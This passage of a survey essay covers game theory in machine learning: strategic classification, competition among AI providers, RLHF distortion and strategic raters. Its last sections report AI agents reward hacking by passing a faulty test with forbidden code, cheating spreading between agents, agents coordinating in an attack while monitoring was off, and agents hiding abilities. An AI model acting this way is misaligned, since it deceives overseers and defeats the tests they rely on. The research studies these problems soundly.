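A principal that changes its rule slowly is in effect committed to it, because agents can count on the rule staying in place. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) had already shown that relative speed can decide who leads when both sides learn. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers write messages to get past it. If the provider retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their messages weekly, the spammers lead, because they do best with messages that will get past whatever filter the provider builds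 in response. Möhlmann and Zalmanson observed ride-share drivers doing something similar, logging off together to trigger higher fares and then coming back.

Zrnic and colleagues prove that play approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the slower side leads, if it is slow enough relative to the other side and both sides' losses are well behaved. A principal who can choose its speed can therefore choose whether to lead. Leading is better for the principal in the two-by-two game, but not in every game.

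Suppose a principal predicts an outcome from one feature whose true weight is 1, and people can together shift that feature by up to 2 units to raise their predictions. If they shift it by m, the best-fitting model lowers the weight to 1/(1 + m²), and predictions rise by m/(1 + m²). When the principal moves first, people face a fixed rule and shift the full 2 units. The principal anticipates this and sets the weight at 1/5, so predictions rise by 0.4. When people move first, they stop at 1 unit because they foresee that a larger shift will lower the weight further, and predictions rise by 0.5. The principal also does better, because its loss above the unavoidable noise falls from 0.4 to 0.25. This outcome requires people to act together, as the model assumes, but any individual could gain by shifting farther than the rest.

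### Agents who forecast

All the principal's guarantees so far assume that agents see its strategy. But a smuggler watching a port sees only where the patrol boats went and doesn't know the probabilities used to choose their routes. Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang (2023), in *Calibrated Stackelberg Games*, therefore study an agent who forecasts the principal's strategy and plays a best response to the forecast. They require only that the forecasts be calibrated, meaning that the principal's average play over the rounds with a given forecast matches that forecast. Many forecasting methods have this property, so the principal doesn't need to know which one the agent uses.

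They prove that the principal's long-run average payoff can approach the Stackelberg value but cannot exceed it. The two-by-two game shows why. In the rounds where the agent forecasts an even chance of Down and goes Right, the principal would like to play Up every time and earn 3. But then Down would never occur in those rounds, and the forecast would not be calibrated. If the forecast is calibrated, the principal plays Down in half of those rounds and averages 2.5. Likewise, for any other forecast, the principal averages what it would have earned by committing to the forecast strategy, which is at most the Stackelberg value.

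To approach that value, the principal can keep a strategy in place until the forecasts adjust to it. The agent's responses are then near-best, and the principal can search with methods that tolerate small errors, as in the 2022 paper. The speed of this search depends on how quickly the forecasts adjust. Ordinary calibration is measured over the whole sequence of rounds, so forecasts may be badly off for long stretches. Haghtalab and colleagues give a forecasting algorithm that is calibrated over every stretch, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the stretch's length. Because the number of possible forecasts grows exponentially with the size of the principal's strategy space, they group forecasts by the action they lead the agent to take instead of checking each one separately.

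An agent who best-responds to such forecasts has no swap regret, meaning it could not have done noticeably better by replacing every use of one action with another, such as going Left each time it went Right. Ordinary low regret gives an agent less protection. Braverman and colleagues showed in 2018 that a seller can take almost all the gains from trade with a buyer who uses EXP3, a common low-regret algorithm.

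The calibrated agent knows much less than the agent in the 2022 paper and doesn't try to mislead anyone. In both cases, the principal can learn enough to earn nearly its Stackelberg value.

### When both sides choose how to learn

In *Is Knowledge Power?*, Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) ask whether this still holds when both sides plan for the long run. Two players repeatedly play a game drawn at random from a distribution they both know, and each receives a signal about which game it is. A signal of precision p reveals the game with probability p and is otherwise a fresh random draw. Each player then chooses an algorithm for the whole interaction, and this choice is itself a game, called the meta-game. A pair of algorithms is in equilibrium if neither player could raise its long-run average payoff by switching algorithms.

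If one player knows the game for certain, there is always an equilibrium in which that player earns its Stackelberg value. The informed player plays its best commitment in every round, and the other player uses an algorithm with no swap regret, which requires no knowledge of the game. Neither gains by switching, because the other player ends up best-responding and the informed player cannot earn more than its Stackelberg value against an opponent with no swap regret.

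The less informed player has no such guarantee. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, for any precision below 1, there are games in which that player falls short of its average Stackelberg value by a fixed amount in every equilibrium, however long play continues. Their example uses two equally likely games. The informed player chooses A or B, and the uninformed player, who has no useful signal, chooses C or D. Each cell lists the informed player's payoff first.

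| | Game 1: C | Game 1: D | Game 2: C | Game 2: D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 16, 1 | 16, −32 | 1, 1 | 0, −32 |
| B | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0.9, 0 | 0.1, 2 |

The uninformed player's payoffs are the same in both games, so it can't tell from them which game it is playing. If it knew, it would commit to C in game 1, where the informed player always prefers A, and earn 1. In game 2 it would commit to D and earn 2, because the informed player would choose B. Its average Stackelberg value is therefore 1.5.

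To earn that much, the uninformed player would have to play D almost always in game 2 and almost never in game 1. But the informed player gets only 0.1 in game 2 when it plays B and the uninformed player plays D. It can get 1 instead by playing A, as it would in game 1, to make the uninformed player think they are in game 1. The uninformed player can't respond by always playing D, because it would lose 32 a round in game 1.

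The theorem shows that such games exist, not that they are typical. When the less informed player has a more precise signal, the proof needs more extreme payoffs. For a signal of precision 0.9, the payoffs of 16 and −32 become 304 and −608.

In a variant with one more action for each player, there is an equilibrium in which the less informed player learns from its own best responses which game it is in, but no equilibrium gives it the Stackelberg value. If the less informed player used this knowledge to its own advantage, the informed player would switch to an algorithm that concealed the game. By contrast, a player whose signals from outside the interaction become perfectly accurate over time can reach its Stackelberg value in some equilibrium.

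When neither player is certain which game they are in, the one with the better signal may not have the advantage. In another of the paper's examples, one player's payoffs from a particular action are between 1 and 2 in the first game and between 3 and 7 in the second, so that player can identify the game after a single round. The other player's payoffs are the same in both games, so it learns nothing from them, even if it began with the better signal. For any two signal precisions below 1, and for either player, there are games in which that player cannot reach its average Stackelberg value in any equilibrium.

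In the 2022 result, an uninformed learner also faces someone who knows both sides' payoffs, so a difference in knowledge doesn't explain the opposite conclusions. The main difference in this example is patience. Suppose the uninformed player tries D once and acts on the response only after a delay. In game 2, the informed player gives up 0.1 now by bluffing with A, and later earns 1 a round instead of 0.1. If it discounts with γ = 0.9, a delay of 43 rounds makes the later gain worth less than the 0.1 it gives up, so the bluff is not worthwhile. The uninformed player may lose 32 on the trial if the game turns out to be game 1, but a single loss hardly affects a long-run average. The players in the meta-game don't discount, so no delay much shorter than the whole interaction would stop the bluff.

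The papers also differ in whether one player commits first. In the 2022 paper, the principal fixes its algorithm and the agent takes it as given, whereas in the meta-game each algorithm must be a best response to the other. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues attribute the earlier positive results largely to pairs of algorithms that do not meet this condition. However, committing first would not help the uninformed player in their example, because whatever algorithm that player announced, a patient opponent in game 2 could still act as it would in game 1.

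## Competing AI providers, diverse users and interacting AI agents, 2022 to 2026

In the settings described so far, principals did not compete for agents, but search engines and chatbot companies can lose users to rivals. In an ordinary market this threat protects customers, since a shop has to match the price of a neighbour who sells the same goods. Haghtalab and her coauthors studied how well it protects users when services learn from their users.

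*Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) models two platforms that each commit to a learning algorithm for making recommendations. Each user then picks a platform and stays with it. The platforms want as many users as possible, and the users want good recommendations. If there is only one user, competition gives that user the best service any available algorithm could provide. With many users, a platform's quality also depends on how much data other users supply.

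Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that when platforms keep their data to themselves, the level of service in equilibrium can be anywhere between what the best algorithm gives a lone user and what it gives when everyone uses it together, and only in that range. Users may therefore get no benefit from one another's data. For example, suppose the best algorithm is worth 60 to a lone user and 90 to each of 1,000 people who use it together. All 1,000 are on a platform whose mediocre algorithm, using everyone's data, gives each of them 61. Nobody wants to leave alone for an empty rival, where even the best algorithm would give only 60. Because they decide separately, they can remain on the worse platform even though each would gain 29 if they all moved together.

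Some policy reports recommend requiring platforms to share data. Sharing removes the large platform's advantage but lets users free-ride, much like participants in federated learning. Someone has to try an unfamiliar option to find out whether it is good, and each user would rather leave that to others. A platform can therefore attract users by experimenting less, so both platforms experiment too little. The proof covers problems with one safe option and one uncertain one, and equilibria in which both platforms choose the same algorithm.

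### Better models, worse service

When providers compete, an improvement in the technology can also leave users worse off. The following example is adapted from *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (2023), by Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, including Haghtalab. Three music apps each recommend one of two songs. The first song suits 60% of listeners and the second suits 40%. The apps can't tell listeners apart, so a single app would recommend the first song to everyone and be wrong 40% of the time. If all three apps did this, each would get a third of the listeners, and any app could get 40% by switching to the second song. In equilibrium, two apps recommend the first song and one recommends the second, so every listener can find an app that suits them.

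Better data let the apps sort listeners into two equal groups. The first song suits 40% of one group and 80% of the other. The lowest error rate a single app can achieve falls from 40% to 30%. In the more evenly divided group, the apps still offer both songs between them. In the other group, an app that switched to the second song would get only 20% of the listeners instead of a third, so all three recommend the first. The remaining 20% of that group, a tenth of all listeners, now have no suitable app. In general, when m equally well-known providers choose between two answers, the minority in a group gets a suitable answer only if it makes up more than 1/m of the group.

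Jagadeesan and colleagues then ran a simulation with 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. Each image stood for a user who wanted it classified correctly. The providers trained simple classifiers on features from one of five existing image networks and took turns adjusting them to win users. With three providers, users got better results with features from VGG16 than with those from AlexNet, although a single provider would make substantially more errors with VGG16. ResNet50 is more accurate than AlexNet for a single provider, and it was also better for users with three or four providers, but with five or eight, users did better with AlexNet. The reversal therefore also occurs outside the song example, but it depends on how many providers compete.

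The model leaves out prices and data collection. It also assumes that all providers build on the same pretrained model and that users make some mistakes as they discover by trial which provider suits them.

### When competition helps

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) reach a much more favourable conclusion in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. They imagine a doctor who consults medical chatbots built by drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants to sell its own drug. Suppose three companies each sell one drug and value a prescription at the patient's benefit, plus 0.3 if the drug is their own. The average of the three valuations is the patient's benefit plus 0.1, whichever drug the doctor prescribes. Apart from that constant, the doctor's goal is a weighted average of the companies' goals (mathematically, it lies in their convex hull).

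If the chatbots' answers lead the doctor to worse treatments than full information would, the average of the companies' payoffs is also lower than it could be, so at least one company would gain from a fully informed doctor. If that company's chatbot can supply the information by itself, the company will have it do so. The doctor therefore does as well in every equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned chatbot. Collina and colleagues prove related results for a user who makes mistakes and for one who tests all the models and then relies on the best.

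The result depends on which companies take part. If the maker of one drug has no chatbot, every average of the other companies' goals is biased against that drug. The result also requires the companies to commit to how their chatbots answer and to reach an equilibrium. Some evidence supports the convex-hull condition. On a wide range of survey questions, a mixture of language models' answers matched people's opinions better than any single model did. Mixtures also did well on ethical judgements, but the simulated models in that test used reworded versions of the prompt that defined the target, so their errors were likely to cancel.

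The optimistic and pessimistic results differ mainly in what one provider can do alone. A drug company's chatbot can fully inform the doctor whatever its rivals do. But a platform without users lacks the data to offer the best recommendations, and a music app can't satisfy both sides of a group if it can't tell the members apart. The providers' goals also differ. The drug companies care about what the doctor prescribes, and those interests can offset one another, while the platforms and apps care only about how many users they have.

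### What comparisons leave out

Even a provider with no competitors has to decide whose preferences its model should follow. Developers usually train models on people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between pairs of answers, the developer uses their choices to estimate a score for each answer, and the model learns to produce answers with high scores. Using a single set of scores treats everyone as one typical user. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang calculate in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) how much this can reduce average utility when users disagree.

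They give each user a separate Bradley–Terry model, a standard description of noisy choice. If a user gets utility u(x) from answer x and u(y) from answer y, both between 0 and 1, the user prefers x with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).

The number β measures how reliably people choose the answer that is better for them. At β = 10, people choose the better answer 95% of the time when the utility gap is 0.3, so a gap of 1 can add at most five percentage points. Comparisons therefore give little information about how strongly people feel.

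Suppose that for 60% of users, answer A is worth 0.3 and answer B is worth 0, while for the other 40%, A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. A wins about 57% of comparisons, so RLHF favours A, even though average utility is 0.18 for A and 0.40 for B. Adding more users would not help if each makes only one comparison, because very different populations can produce the same data. For example, A would also win 57% of the time if it were worth 0.029 more than B to everybody, and in that case A would be the right choice.

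The best answer here is about 2.2 times as good as the one RLHF picks. An alignment method's distortion is the largest such ratio over all possible populations. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 5 at β = 10.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture beats more than half the time. No method does better in the worst case, but it can still choose badly, and in the example with two answers it also picks A. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, a survey by Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), explains that methods of this kind define an aligned model as one that no rival beats in comparisons, which differs from maximising utility.

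The table gives the bounds for unlimited data. Developers usually keep a model close to its starting point during this training, and the last column includes that constraint. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate scoring step but is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis.

| Method | Distortion without the constraint | Distortion with the constraint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
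| RLHF and DPO | between about β and β²/4 for large β | can grow exponentially with β, or without limit for some ways of choosing pairs |

The exponential case needs three answers. In an example with β = 10, two users in 10,000 value only b, at 1, while everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Both a and b rarely beat c, but b does so slightly more often because of the few users who value it. If c appears in comparisons about 30,000 times as often as a or b, the comparisons with c determine the scores, and b scores higher than a. If the original model also almost never produces c, the constraint effectively limits the choice to a and b. RLHF then picks b, which gives an average utility of 0.0002, compared with 0.1 for a. Nash learning compares a and b directly and picks a, which wins 73% of the time.

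Few developers would collect data that lopsided. When the compared answers come from the original model, the lower bound for RLHF with the constraint is about β, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how much worse it can do.

### Raters who exaggerate

These theorems assume sincere feedback, meaning that people's choices reflect their own utilities and not a plan to influence the model. Other researchers have studied feedback without this assumption. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that a rater in ordinary pooled RLHF gains by overstating their preferences and would always gain more by exaggerating further.

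Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that one strategic rater can make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad by claiming to care intensely about a feature of the answers that matters to nobody. A method is strategyproof if honesty is always in every rater's interest. But with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility in the worst case. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which such a method must either follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two options.

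Their remedy takes the median of the raters' estimated preferences on each feature, which limits the incentive to lie but doesn't eliminate it. If five raters put weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on brevity, and the last one claims 100 instead, the average jumps from 0.4 to about 20 but the median stays at 0.4. The gain from lying shrinks as each rater makes more comparisons. The resulting model approaches the best one as the number of raters grows, if comparisons per rater grow faster than the square of the number of raters. The guarantee also requires that the model can vary each feature independently, which is doubtful for features such as brevity and thoroughness.

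Another approach is to reward honesty over time. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) treats repeated rating as a game and looks for rules for weighting raters so that honest ones end up with more influence or pay.

### Serving more than one kind of user

Public rankings of language models have the same problem as RLHF. On the website LMArena, users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, and the site fits a single Bradley–Terry score to each model. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models. In one population, 60% of users rank them a, b, c, d, e, f, and 40% rank them in the opposite order. In another population, everyone's favourite is a, b or c. Both populations produce the same win rates for every pair, and therefore the same leaderboard, with a, b and c at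 the top. In the second population, the top three include every user's favourite, but in the first, they are the three models that 40% of users like least.

To rule this out, Haghtalab and colleagues use local stability, a condition from the theory of elections. The top k models are locally stable if, for every excluded model, at most 1/k of users prefer it to all k. In the first population, the top three models a, b and c violate this condition because 40% of users prefer f to all three. Putting f in the top three would satisfy it.

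Their algorithm builds a list in rounds, each time adding models that suit users whom the earlier choices served badly. It needs roughly k comparisons from each user, up to logarithmic factors and constants. For a single list of k models, it guarantees that no excluded model is the choice of more than about 16/k of users. For a full ranking, this bound rises to about 64/k. Since no share of users can exceed 100%, both bounds are trivially true for the top ten, the part of a leaderboard that most people read.

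The algorithm did much better in a simulation based on LMArena data. Haghtalab and colleagues took 20 leading models and created artificial users whose rankings clustered around those of the 20 largest prompt categories. The Bradley–Terry ranking violated local stability at the top four and top five when users clustered tightly, and at the top five when they clustered moderately. It satisfied local stability throughout when users varied widely within each category. Two versions of the new method satisfied it in every case. The users had to be artificial because the algorithm chooses which models each person compares, so it can't run on votes the site has already collected.

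Unlike a leaderboard, which must show everyone the same ranking, a chatbot can adapt its answers to what it knows about each user. In the example with answers A and B, giving each group its preferred answer raises average utility from 0.40, the most a single answer can achieve, to 0.58. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning so that the distortion bound of Gölz and colleagues holds simultaneously for every group in a given collection, even when the groups overlap. If almost all members of a group share a favourite answer that the model is free to give, the group's distortion approaches the ideal value of 1.

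In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. Someone has to name the groups before training, and the system must know who belongs to each one. Local stability doesn't require predefined groups, but it only ensures that large groups find something they like near the top.

### AI agents among other AI agents

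Much AI safety research examines one model at a time, including a 2023 study Haghtalab co-wrote on why the safety training of language models can fail. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is a report on what can go wrong when AI agents interact. Haghtalab is one of its almost fifty authors. The report lists her as an adviser and states that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

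Hammond and colleagues describe three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, AI agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, AI agents with different goals fail to cooperate, which can happen even if each faithfully serves its own user. In collusion, AI agents cooperate where they should not, for instance by keeping prices high. They also list seven factors that make such failures more likely.

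| Risk factor | How it causes trouble |
| --- | --- |
| Information asymmetries | Private information leads to deception or failed bargains |
| Network effects | A small change in one AI agent or connection alters the whole group |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours undesirable behaviour |
| Destabilising dynamics | AI agents adapt to one another in feedback loops |
| Commitment and trust | AI agents can't make believable promises, so they miss mutual gains |
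| Emergent agency | A group acquires abilities or goals that no member has |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of AI agents create new ways to attack and be attacked |

Several of these have since appeared in practice. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes an attack on the company Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The agents coordinated through an unintended channel, and some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing so. Anderson, who works for the foundation that published the 2025 report, cautions that the evidence is incomplete. OpenAI had turned off some monitoring, and the agents probably found the channel only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

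Controlled experiments can separate the influence of peers from such circumstances. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 AI agents based on six leading models. In the basic experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted and 4% among those that saw only honest work.

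Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly all cheats, 34% of the AI agents that saw the rejected code still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission. There is direct evidence for this, because cheating among lone AI agents rose from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68 when a single sentence told them that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. But a cheat also shows how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass, which would explain why AI agents copied rejected ones.

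In networks of 256 AI agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three rounds after the cheat first appeared, 30% of agents were cheating, or 12% if honest agents posted warnings. In small teams, a warning worked well if nobody had labelled the cheat, with 20% of agents cheating afterwards, but 82% still cheated if the record showed the cheat as accepted.

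Other results suggest limits to how far the cheating spreads. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 AI agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test.

### Alignment as an incentive problem

Several papers from 2026 apply the economics of delegation to AI agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* argues that an AI agent with private information and different goals poses the same problem as an employee whom a manager can't fully observe. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* treats reward design as a Stackelberg game in which the reward designer is the principal and the language model is the agent that responds.

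Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study AI agents whose preferences and abilities are both unknown. They assume that an AI agent can hide an ability but can't fake one. This assumption lets them characterise which behaviour a designer can induce, including when a capable AI agent would gain by pretending to be weak.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds an auditor that also responds to incentives. In the basic game, a solver gains 1 from giving a persuasive wrong answer, and an auditor decides whether to check. If getting caught lowers the solver's payoff by 4, the solver is indifferent between honesty and cheating when the auditor checks a quarter of its answers. If the auditor gains 2 for each catch, loses 0.5 for each check and loses another 0.5 when the checked answer is honest, it is indifferent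 between checking and not checking when 60% of answers are honest. Raising the solver's penalty from 4 to 8 halves the rate of checking but leaves honesty at 60% in equilibrium, because the level of honesty at which checking stops being worthwhile depends on the auditor's own payoffs.

This equilibrium is generally unstable when both sides learn gradually, so Agarwal and colleagues keep adjusting the rewards during training. They tried this with two AI agents based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with one writing code and the other checking it. Hallucinations fell by up to 52% relative to the best alternative they tested. On a separate coding benchmark, the reduction was 32% relative to training with a fixed right-or-wrong reward. Rewards of this kind affect an AI agent through training, but the agents in Vaid's experiments had fixed weights and started cheating because of what they read.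 A designer would therefore also have to control what AI agents see of one another's work.
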